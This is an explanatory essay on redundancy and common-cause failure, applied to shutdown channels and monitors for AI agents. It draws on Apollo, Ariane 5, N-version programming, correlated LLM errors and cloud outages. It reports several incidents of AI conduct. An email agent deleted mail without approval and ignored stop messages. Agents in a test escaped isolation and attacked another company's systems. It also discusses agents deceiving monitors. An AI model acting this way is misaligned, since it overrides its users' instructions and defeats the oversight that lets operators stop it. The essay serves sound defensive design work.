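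The last Apollo flight, a joint mission with the Soviet Union in July 1975, showed the value of having a manual backup as well as duplicate automatic circuits. During the descent, a miscommunication left the automatic landing system switched off, and neither of its duplicate circuits could open the parachutes until the crew turned it on. When nothing happened at 24,000 feet, an astronaut used the manual switches to jettison the parachute cover at 19,700 feet and then deploy the first parachutes.

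The capsule landed, but its thrusters had stayed on too long, and toxic propellant vapour entered the cabin. One astronaut passed out, and the crew spent two weeks in hospital. The commander had insisted on using the entry checklist from Apollo 10, which included a precaution against a faulty switch arming the system early and opening the parachutes too soon. NASA had since rewired the switches to remove that danger, and the outdated precaution helped to delay the parachutes.

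Johnson also warns that unnecessary redundancy adds complexity, cost and risk. Apollo had three fuel cells because the technology was new to spaceflight, but only two main power lines because engineers already trusted that equipment. For the Space Shuttle, the electrical engineers recommended keeping two lines, but NASA required three, which made the power system more complicated and expensive.

On Apollo 10, one fuel cell failed in lunar orbit. A second set off an alarm soon afterwards but kept working after the crew reduced the electrical load. Johnson concluded that critical systems should be able to survive two faults, and that supplies such as electricity needed even more protection on flights beyond Earth orbit. He would base the amount of redundancy on how critical a function is, how mature its technology is and how much experience engineers have with it.

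Johnson does not describe any failure caused by the Shuttle's third power line, so that example rests mainly on his engineering judgement. The parachute sneak circuit and the Skylab ring are stronger evidence for his warning, because in both cases something engineers added to make the system more reliable created a new way for it to fail.

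## How much does a second channel add?

Engineers estimate the value of a backup by multiplying failure probabilities. If each of two channels fails once in a thousand attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million. In Apollo's tests, some pairs were not independent, such as the two explosive cords lying in the same corrosive glue. For pairs like that, multiplying far underestimates the chance that both fail.

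### The arithmetic of four relays

Let *a* be the probability that a relay fails open during a mission, meaning its contacts stay apart when they should meet and the charge does not fire. Let *b* be the probability that it fails closed, meaning its contacts meet without a command and the charge may fire early.

With two relays in series, either one can block the current by failing open, so the probability that the channel fails to fire is 2*a* − *a*², or about 2*a* when *a* is small. The channel fires early only if both relays fail closed, which has probability *b*².

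Apollo put two such channels in parallel. Separation fails only if both channels fail, which has a probability of (2*a*)², or 4*a*². Separation happens early if either channel closes by itself, which has a probability of about 2*b*². The last two columns of the table use *a* = *b* = 0.001, a round number for illustration.

| Arrangement | Fails to fire | Fires early | Failures to fire per million | Early firings per million |
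|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | *a* | *b* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two relays in series | 2*a* | *b*² | 2,000 | 1 |
| Two relays in parallel | *a*² | 2*b* | 1 | 2,000 |
| Two parallel channels, each with two relays in series | 4*a*² | 2*b*² | 4 | 2 |
| Three parallel channels, each with two relays in series | 8*a*³ | 3*b*² | 0.008 | 3 |

Two single relays in parallel almost never fail to fire, but they fire early twice as often as one relay. Apollo's four relays are less likely than one relay to fail to fire or to fire early. A third channel makes failures to fire even rarer but early firings slightly more common.

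An AI agent with two stop buttons, either of which works alone, resembles the two single relays in parallel. The second button makes a failed shutdown much less likely but roughly doubles the number of false shutdowns, unless each button has its own check, such as a confirmation request.

The same arithmetic applies to linked channels. Suppose a wire joined Apollo's two channels between their first and second relays, so that current could enter through either first relay and leave through either second relay. The circuit would then fail to fire only if both first relays or both second relays failed open, with probability 2*a*², half the risk without the link. It would fire early if at least one relay in each position failed closed, with probability of about 4*b*², twice the risk without the link.

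Johnson's 2018 paper gives NASA's reliability goal for the service module after it separated from the command module as 0.999985, or 15 failures in a million missions. A single relay that failed once in a thousand missions would have fallen far short of that goal. Four such relays in Apollo's arrangement would have met it, but only if their failures were independent.

### The share that hits both channels

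The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence in the simplest possible way. It divides the failures of each channel into a share, β, whose causes disable both channels at once, and a remainder that strikes each channel separately. If one channel fails with probability *q*, both fail with probability

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

For a channel of two relays in series, *q* is 0.002. Suppose β is 0.05, so that one channel failure in 20 has a shared cause. The probability that a shared cause makes both channels fail is then 100 in a million, which is 25 times the 4 in a million estimated by treating failures as independent. Adding independent failures brings the total to about 104 in a million, well above a goal of 15 in a million.

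A third channel hardly helps, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables it too. The total falls only from 104 to about 100 in a million. Keeping two channels and halving β lowers it to about 54. Once two channels exist, reducing what they share therefore helps more than adding another.

The formula also limits how much a backup can help. Both channels fail with a probability of at least β*q*, so a second channel can make failures rarer by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here. Making each channel more reliable does not raise that limit. Shared failures account for most double failures once β exceeds *q*, which for these relays means once more than one failure in 500 is shared.

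Shared causes also weaken the protection against early firing. If 5 per cent of a relay's accidental closures also closed its partner, the two channels would fire early about 100 times in a million instead of twice. Apollo's engineers mounted the relays in each pair at right angles to prevent such shared closures.

The model is crude, because a real cause may disable two of three channels and leave the third working, in which case the third channel is worth more than the formula suggests. More detailed models handle this but need more data, and even β is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Many engineers estimate β from a checklist that scores how well a design separates its channels and how carefully staff maintain them. NASA's *Common Cause Failure Modeling* notes that data on launch vehicles is especially limited, and that analysts at the Marshall Space Flight Center use generic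 figures from the nuclear regulator.

Even without a reliable number, the model can be used to look for common-cause failures. Each needs a cause and something that exposes both channels to it, such as a shared design, location or maintenance routine. NASA dealt with the corroded cords by removing the cause. Using a different glue for each cord would have removed the link between them instead, and might have protected the separation even if nobody had found the corrosion.

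### Two copies of one program

Relays often fail from wear, and two relays seldom wear out at the same moment. Software instead fails when an input triggers a mistake in the program, and every copy of the program contains the same mistake.

Such a mistake destroyed the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its motion and orientation. One was in use, and the other ran in parallel as a backup with identical hardware and software. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

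The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the accident to one calculation. The software had to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, whose slower horizontal acceleration kept the number within range. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit shut down a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read that unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

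The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It was left over from an earlier design, like the wire on AS-201. The unit's designers had expected random hardware faults, and switching off the faulty unit and relying on the other is a sensible response to those. For a software fault, the two units had a β of 1, so the backup added no protection.

Two copies of a stop program on separate machines would give an AI agent's operators the same kind of protection. If one machine lost power, the other could still stop the agent, but an unusual input that crashed one copy would probably crash the other too.

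### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the two programs. In N-version programming, several teams work separately from the same requirements. Their programs then run side by side on the same inputs while another program compares the outputs. By the mid-1980s Swedish State Railways was using two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 used a similar pair for the flaps and slats on its wings.

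The case for multi-version programming rested on the assumption that people working separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, at one university in Virginia and another in California, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

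Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent.

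In some pairs, the second program gave no protection against the first one's failures. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one written in California failed on every one of those inputs. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

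The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development process and that the program was too small and too little tested. Their own six-language study had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that shared failures matter more than identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-language study had not reported a statistical test for such failures. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its programmers used a method close to the one the critics preferred, and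 one of the critics worked on the analysis, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, but all these experiments relied on students, so they don't show how professional teams would do.

The extra programs still helped. In the 1986 data, a single program failed about 7 times in 10,000 on average, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed about 4 times in 100,000, or roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed about once in a million times.

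A team that wants a second shutdown program today might ask an AI coding agent to write it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidates, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

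Changing the programming language gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

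Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at overriding one program that fails when the others don't, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

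More experiments of this kind could not prove that two critical programs fail independently. To be 95 per cent confident that a pair fails together less than once in a million uses, engineers would need about three million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the arguments for assuming it without testing are too weak.

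### Two ways to stop a reactor

The designers of Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors went further and made the two channels work by different physical means. Each reactor has two shutdown systems, and either one can stop the chain reaction alone. Both put a neutron-absorbing material into the core, but they share very little else.

The first system uses solid rods containing cadmium, which electromagnetic clutches hold above the core. The rods drop when the system cuts power to the clutches or the power fails, so the system is fail-safe. The second system uses pressurised helium to force a gadolinium nitrate solution through nozzles into the heavy water around the fuel. The rods enter from above and the liquid from the side. A distorted channel that jammed the rods would not block the nozzles, and a helium leak would not stop the rods from dropping.

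Each shutdown system also has its own sensors and its own logic for deciding when to act, and neither relies on the equipment that controls the reactor in normal operation. Canadian regulators expect each system to be unavailable no more than a thousandth of the time. If the two were fully independent, both would be unavailable at once no more than about a millionth of the time.

The two systems are not quite independent, since they share a site and an analysis of which accidents to expect. Both sets of sensors could miss an accident that nobody had thought of. But the systems still have far less in common than two programs written from one specification. They are expensive, because the operators must maintain and test two unrelated machines and gather separate evidence for each. NASA made the opposite choice with its initiator.

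### Channels that wait for an AI's judgement

Some shutdown channels start with a monitor, another AI model that reads what the agent is doing and calls for a stop if it judges the behaviour to be dangerous. Adding a second monitor provides a second channel only to the extent that it notices dangerous behaviour the first one misses, even if the two come from different companies.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying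 the two best monitors may therefore not provide two that fail independently.

That study measured how alike the mistakes were, but how often both models are wrong at once matters more for a shutdown channel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

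Kohli converts the correlation between judges into a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges counted as about 2.2. However many judges joined the panel, the total could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, which is the same kind of ceiling that β puts on a backup channel. The panel did no better than its best single member. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagreed, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors were matters of opinion. Kohli found that the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

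Averages over pairs can also make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or about 5 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A problem that every model gets wrong corresponds to a shared cause that disables every channel, and measuring the channels two at a time can miss it.

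The work closest to a pair of monitors is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of models judge the same factual claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If both members of a pair accept false claims at the same rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

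*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, the second term is close to ρ*p*, so ρ has almost the same role as β had for the relays. The researchers used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two monitors each missed a tenth of dangerous actions, together they would miss 3.3 per cent with a correlation of 0.26, and 1 per cent if they were independent.

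Choosing models from different families helped less than one would expect from the lower correlation. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9. A less similar model may be less accurate, and its extra errors can cancel the benefit. Someone choosing a second monitor should therefore measure how often the pair fails together rather than assume that using a different model family is enough.

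Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator could give two monitors a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both monitors accept both statements, they must have shared an error. The check cannot detect the error if both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

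All four studies used fixed questions, none of which came from an agent trying to hide what it was doing. An agent that had learned what one monitor overlooks might deceive a similar monitor the same way, and the two monitors' failures could then be much more correlated than their ordinary errors.

### Do safety techniques fail together?

Developers also try to train models so that nobody needs to stop them. How much protection this training adds depends on how independent its failures are from those of the other layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether such layers are independent, and give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

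They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and AI systems that collude with one another. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. These are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. The last two were vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of those six.

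Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. In Dung and Mai's analysis, both clearly fail under only one shared condition, when a model behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations. Dung and Mai would often prioritize research on a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

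Their analysis, which they call highly exploratory, rests on argument rather than measured failures. It leaves out monitoring, so it gives no estimate of β for a shutdown channel. But it suggests that a monitor may not be independent of the agent it watches when developers have trained both in the same way, because the flaw that led the agent to misbehave might also lead the monitor to approve the misbehavior.

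The operators of the payment agent could come closer to the CANDU pattern by pairing an AI monitor with a rule that involves no model. Their bank could block further payments once the day's total passed a fixed limit. This block would still work if an invoice's wording fooled every monitor. But the company would have only one channel against frauds that kept the total below the limit, whereas either CANDU system can shut down the reactor by itself.

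## How is a running AI agent stopped today?

When an AI monitor or an employee notices an agent misbehaving, they still need a way to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, Perez (2026) points out that the agent runtime is conventional software. People can therefore halt it by conventional means, such as revoking a credential or cutting a connection, regardless of what the model writes.

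Most widely used agents have some kind of stop function. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation available at the end of 2025 for 30 agents. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four that work autonomously. On some business platforms, a company can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw an agent from service. The researchers did not test any of the stop functions.

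People seldom stop an AI system while it is causing harm. Perez had two language models classify reports from the public AI Incident Database and found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. When a stop was possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes they more often lacked clear authority. These proportions are approximate because language models can share mistakes.

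### From the conversation to the power supply

The table lists eight ways to stop an agent, starting with the one nearest the model. The speeds assume that someone has decided to act and that the command arrives.

| Channel | Who holds it | What it cuts | How fast it acts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message in the conversation | Anyone whose messages the agent accepts | The current task, if the runtime or the model responds to the message | Seconds, or after the current step | The runtime and background commands |
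| Interrupt in the runtime | The user or developer | The current model reply or tool call | At once, or after the current reply | Commands and remote jobs already under way |
| Ending the process or container | The host machine's administrator | The runtime | Seconds | Separate processes and jobs on other machines |
| Blocking tools at a gateway | The company's software or security staff | Requests that pass through the gateway | At the next request | The model, the runtime and tools reached another way |
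| Revoking credentials | The administrator of each account | Access to that account | At the next request, or when a temporary pass expires | The runtime and its other accounts |
| Cutting off the model | The model provider | New output from the model | At the next request | The runtime, which may switch to another model |
| Isolating the network | The network or cloud administrator | Traffic to and from the host | Seconds | Work on the host and jobs elsewhere |
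| Removing power | Anyone who can reach the machine or its supply | Everything on the host | At once, after the journey there | Jobs on other machines |

The runtime may recognise a stop message and end the task without calling the model. Otherwise the message is added to the text the model reads on its next turn, and the agent stops only if the model's reply makes it stop. Perez points out that in that case the model weighs the instruction against everything else it has read.

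This channel can also cause a false shutdown. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

An interrupt is a command to the runtime rather than to the model, and products differ in how quickly it acts. OpenHands' *Add documentation for conversation.interrupt() feature* (2026) explains that in OpenHands, an open-source system for running coding agents, the pause function waits for the model to finish its current reply, while the interrupt function cancels the reply. AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent*, a guide for developers, describes an interrupt that works at any point while the model is replying or a tool is running, and lets the agent resume cleanly. Anthropic offers two ways to run its agent, Claude Code, from a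 Python program, and only one supports interrupts.

The Escape key can have different effects in different products. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Pressing Escape in its text interface cancels the current task, according to the how-to site All Things How. In Claude Code, pressing Escape on the screen that lists background agents returns the user to the command line but leaves the agents running, according to Anthropic's documentation.

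Interrupting the runtime may not stop a tool that is already running. Many agents, including 20 of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, can use tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026). Under the standard's July version, the server running the tool should stop work and free any resources when an agent cancels a request. But the standard lets the server ignore the cancellation message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

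Developers can build such servers in the Ruby programming language with a ready-made kit. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* describes how the kit passes a cancellation on to a tool without forcing it to stop. A long-running tool has to keep checking for a cancellation, so a tool without that check would run until it finished.

Even if the runtime has frozen, the operating system can still end its process or its container, a sealed-off environment in which a program runs on a shared machine. In OpenClaw, typing /stop in a chat ends the current session, while a command on the host stops the main process. All Things How recommends checking afterwards whether anything still answers on that process's connection, because a duplicate may be running.

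A tool gateway is a program between the runtime and its tools that decides which requests may pass. Blocking an agent there takes effect at the agent's next request, but it doesn't block tools the agent reaches by another route, such as commands it runs directly on the host. TechTarget reports that some companies sell control programs that trace what agents do and remove their permissions when they break a rule.

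How quickly a revoked credential stops working depends on how each service checks it. A service that checks every request with the login system will refuse the agent's next request, but one that accepts temporary passes may keep accepting the agent's current pass until it expires. The agent's other accounts stay open, so the administrator needs a complete list of them.

The model provider can stop running the model, though this may affect many customers at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez writes that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. According to an Axios headline Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

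Agents that depended on either model lost access to it, whether or not they had done anything wrong. An agent that could switch to another company's model could have kept working. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let users choose among providers.

Isolating the host from the network leaves the agent free to change local files, and the isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and broke out to the internet, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. An organisation under attack can therefore block an agent's access to its systems but has no way to stop the agent itself.

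Cutting the host's power stops everything running on it and requires no login. But if a company rents the machine in a data centre, its staff usually cannot reach the plug. They have to switch the machine off through the cloud provider's control service, which again requires a login and a working network.

None of these channels necessarily stops an agent's other copies or recalls actions it has already sent. A coding agent may keep editing files after an operator removes one account's credentials, and a job may keep running on another machine after the host loses power. Operators may need several channels for a complete shutdown, and these are not backups for each other if each handles a different part of it.

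### Summer Yue's stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw to sort her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot of the conversation. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved, but it began deleting mail in bulk.

At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what the agent was doing. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued to run commands. She ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted the agent, and stopped the agent there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

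Yue explained that, during compaction, the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the runtime compacts a conversation that grows too long by replacing earlier parts with a summary. The approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. PC Gamer (2026) reported that she called it a "rookie mistake".

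Yue's explanation accounts for the deletions but not for why the stop messages she sent after they had begun failed. An undated change to OpenClaw's code, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, points to a likely reason. The earlier version would not have recognised any of her messages, because it accepted only the /stop command or a message whose whole text was "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt".

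The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which suggests the developers made it in response to her case. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "do not do that", which the change did not add.

By default, OpenClaw now passes an unrecognised message to the model between its replies, while the task continues. Users can choose a setting that makes any new message interrupt the task. If the default was the same in February, each of Yue's messages gave the model more text to read but did not interrupt the task.

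One person on X told Yue that the word "stop" alone would have ended the task. PC Gamer's writer found it strange that she had not tried this and acknowledged that the incident might not have been real. The evidence is mainly her own account and screenshot, although the earlier code fits what she described.

Yue sent three stop messages through a single channel. Each went from the same phone to the same OpenClaw process, which compared it with the same list. Repeating a message can help with an intermittent fault, such as a weak phone signal, but not when every message passes through the same broken part, which corresponds to a β close to 1 in the beta-factor model. Even the word "stop" would have failed if the phone had been offline or the process had frozen.

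The Mac mini was a second channel because Yue could use it without the phone, the chat app or the list of phrases. But she had to be near enough to run to it. If she had been on a train, she would have had only the first channel.

A longer list of phrases makes the first channel more reliable but doesn't add another channel. OpenClaw's /stop command can also end any helper agents started by the current task. To end a command left running in the background, however, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to run a kill command, which works only if the agent does as they ask.

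Yue could have given the agent a credential that let it read mail but not delete it, rather than relying on an instruction in its context. Compaction could not have removed that limit, because the mail service would have enforced it.

### What separate channels can share

An operator may be able to stop an agent with a stop button, a command that deletes the host, or a page for revoking credentials. These act on different parts of the agent, but all three may require logging in through the same system. If that system fails or locks the operator out, the operator can't use any of them.

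The cloud provider's control service is another common dependency. It accepts commands to create, change or delete machines, but the machines can keep running without it. A fault in the service can therefore leave an agent working while its operators cannot delete the machine it runs on.

Even when the login and control services work, the operator's computer has to reach them. It uses DNS to turn a web name into a numerical address, and then needs a network connection to that address. Two websites in different data centres may share name servers, and two buttons on an office computer may rely on the same cable.

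The administrator can be a shared dependency too. If only one person is allowed to use the shutdown channels, an illness or a lost phone can make them all unusable. A second administrator helps, but not if the login system they share fails.

Monitors can share a model provider with the agents they watch. Almost all the agents in the 2025 index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues warned that a service outage could affect many of them at once. If an agent could switch providers but its monitor could not, the agent might keep working through an outage with no monitor to request a stop.

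The following two outages show how a failure in ordinary infrastructure can disable the tools that people would use to respond to it. Neither outage began with an AI agent.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. The company's own report, Facebook (2021), traces the outage to routine maintenance on the network that linked its data centres. A command meant to measure the network's capacity took down all its connections. Facebook had a program to check for and block such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping the command.

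The loss of the network then disabled name lookup. Facebook's name servers were set to stop advertising their addresses if they could not reach the data centres, because losing contact normally meant that their own connection was faulty. Withdrawing one server makes sense when others can take over. This time all the name servers lost contact and stopped advertising together, so the rest of the internet could not find Facebook's servers even though the name servers still worked.

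Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres by their normal route, and the loss of name lookup had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook's separate network for reaching equipment when the main one failed, known as out-of-band access, was also down, and the report does not explain why.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where precautions against intruders made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees elsewhere were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's own security login. Facebook considered better everyday security worth the slower recovery.

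After the connections were restored, engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restarting everything at once could have overloaded equipment. Earlier drills for the loss of a data centre or a whole region helped them do this, but they had never practised losing the network between all the regions.

Someone trying to stop an AI agent in one of those data centres would have met the same obstacles. A remote stop command could not have reached the agent, which might have continued doing local work on a machine that still had power. An in-person fallback would need doors that open when the network is down and someone trained to shut down the right equipment.

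### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Google had an off switch ready before its outage on 12 June 2025. On 29 May, engineers had added a new kind of check to Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google's cloud services against permissions and usage limits. They had also added a "red button" that could turn the new check off, according to Google's incident report, reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

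Google had installed the new code region by region to catch faults early, but the faulty part ran only after a particular policy change, which didn't happen during the rollout. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the red button ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the incident began and finished deploying it within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In larger ones, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for different, increasing lengths of time before trying again.

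Recovery took up to about two hours and 40 minutes in Google's us-central1 region, where engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some of the database traffic elsewhere. Some products took longer. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a record of Google's status updates, puts the full recovery of one service for running AI models at 6:18 pm, more than seven hours after the outage began.

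The outage also disabled the system Google used to tell customers about outages, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes started. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that as well. An operator in this position might not know that a shutdown channel had failed until they tried to use it.

Customers had intermittent trouble reaching the affected services, including the login and permission service, the web console and the machine rental service. But Google reported that infrastructure already in use was unaffected, so an agent on a rented machine could have kept running while its operators struggled to open the console and delete the machine. The outage also affected access to Google's Gemini models, so an agent that depended on them might have stalled, but one using another company's model might not.

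Google planned to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests would go through if one of its checks broke. This protects customers who need a service to stay available. But a company using a similar check to block a dangerous agent would want requests blocked if the check broke, so it should find out which way the check fails before relying on it as a shutdown channel.

TechTarget recommends designing an agent to enter a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its control system. This design could stop an agent that its operators could not reach during an outage like Google's. But a network fault could also stop a healthy agent, so the benefit depends on how much harm a false shutdown would do.

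### A dependency map for the payment agent

The agent that pays a company's suppliers might run on a rented machine in the cloud. Its operators believe they have three shutdown channels. They can press a stop button on a web page, delete the machine, or withdraw the agent's permission to use the key that authorises payments at the bank. In this example, a stop succeeds if the agent can send no more payments.

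The key stays in the cloud provider's key store, which must approve each use. Withdrawing permission there would block the next payment even if the runtime had frozen or the agent had copied itself. Deleting the machine would also work if the runtime had frozen, but it might leave a copy elsewhere. The three channels protect against some different faults.

The operators map their dependencies by listing everything that must work between the decision to stop and the last payment, including steps that everyone takes for granted, such as opening a laptop and signing in. The fourth channel in the table could replace the third.

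| What must work | Stop button | Deleting the machine | Withdrawing the key | Phoning the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Office network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company login system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud control service | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent runtime | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finance manager's mobile phone | No | No | No | Yes |
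| Bank's emergency line | No | No | No | Yes |

The first four rows show dependencies that all three original channels share. If the company's login system fails, the administrator cannot reach the stop button, the machine controls or the key store. All three channels are also lost if the office network goes down or the only administrator is unavailable. If the login system is unavailable for one hour in every thousand, all three channels are unavailable for at least that long.

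A second stop button would have the same dependencies as the first. A second administrator would remove one dependency, and an emergency account with its own password could let two of the channels work without the company login. Someone using that account would still need name lookup and the cloud's control service. A mobile internet connection would bypass the office network, but it wouldn't help if the cloud provider failed.

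The company can make a larger change by asking the bank to block the agent directly. It gives the agent its own account at the bank's payment service, separate from staff accounts. The bank gives the finance manager a device that generates identification codes, and she keeps the emergency number on paper. To stop the agent, she phones the bank from her mobile, identifies herself and asks it to block the agent's account.

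The stop button and the phone call now share no components on the map. The button uses the company's network, login and runtime, while the call uses a mobile network and the bank's staff. If the company's login system failed, the button would stop working but the call would still work. If the bank's emergency line failed, the IT administrator could still use the button.

The company still has to check for dependencies that the map doesn't show. An office phone might use the same network as the computers, so the finance manager uses her mobile. The company should not store the bank's number only in a cloud document, or keep her code device behind a door that won't open when the login system fails. If both channels depend on an email from the same monitoring program, neither will help when that program misses the problem.

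The bank could reduce that last dependency by texting the finance manager whenever the agent makes an unusually large payment, which would give her a warning that did not come through the company's cloud. Both the monitor and the bank's alert might still miss smaller fraudulent payments.

Phoning the bank stops payments, but the agent can still send emails or change records. If the operators need to stop those too, the call is not a complete second channel, and they would have to map each effect separately. They also need to know how quickly the bank acts and whether its phone line is open at night. If it isn't, they could schedule the agent's payments for hours when someone at the bank can block them.

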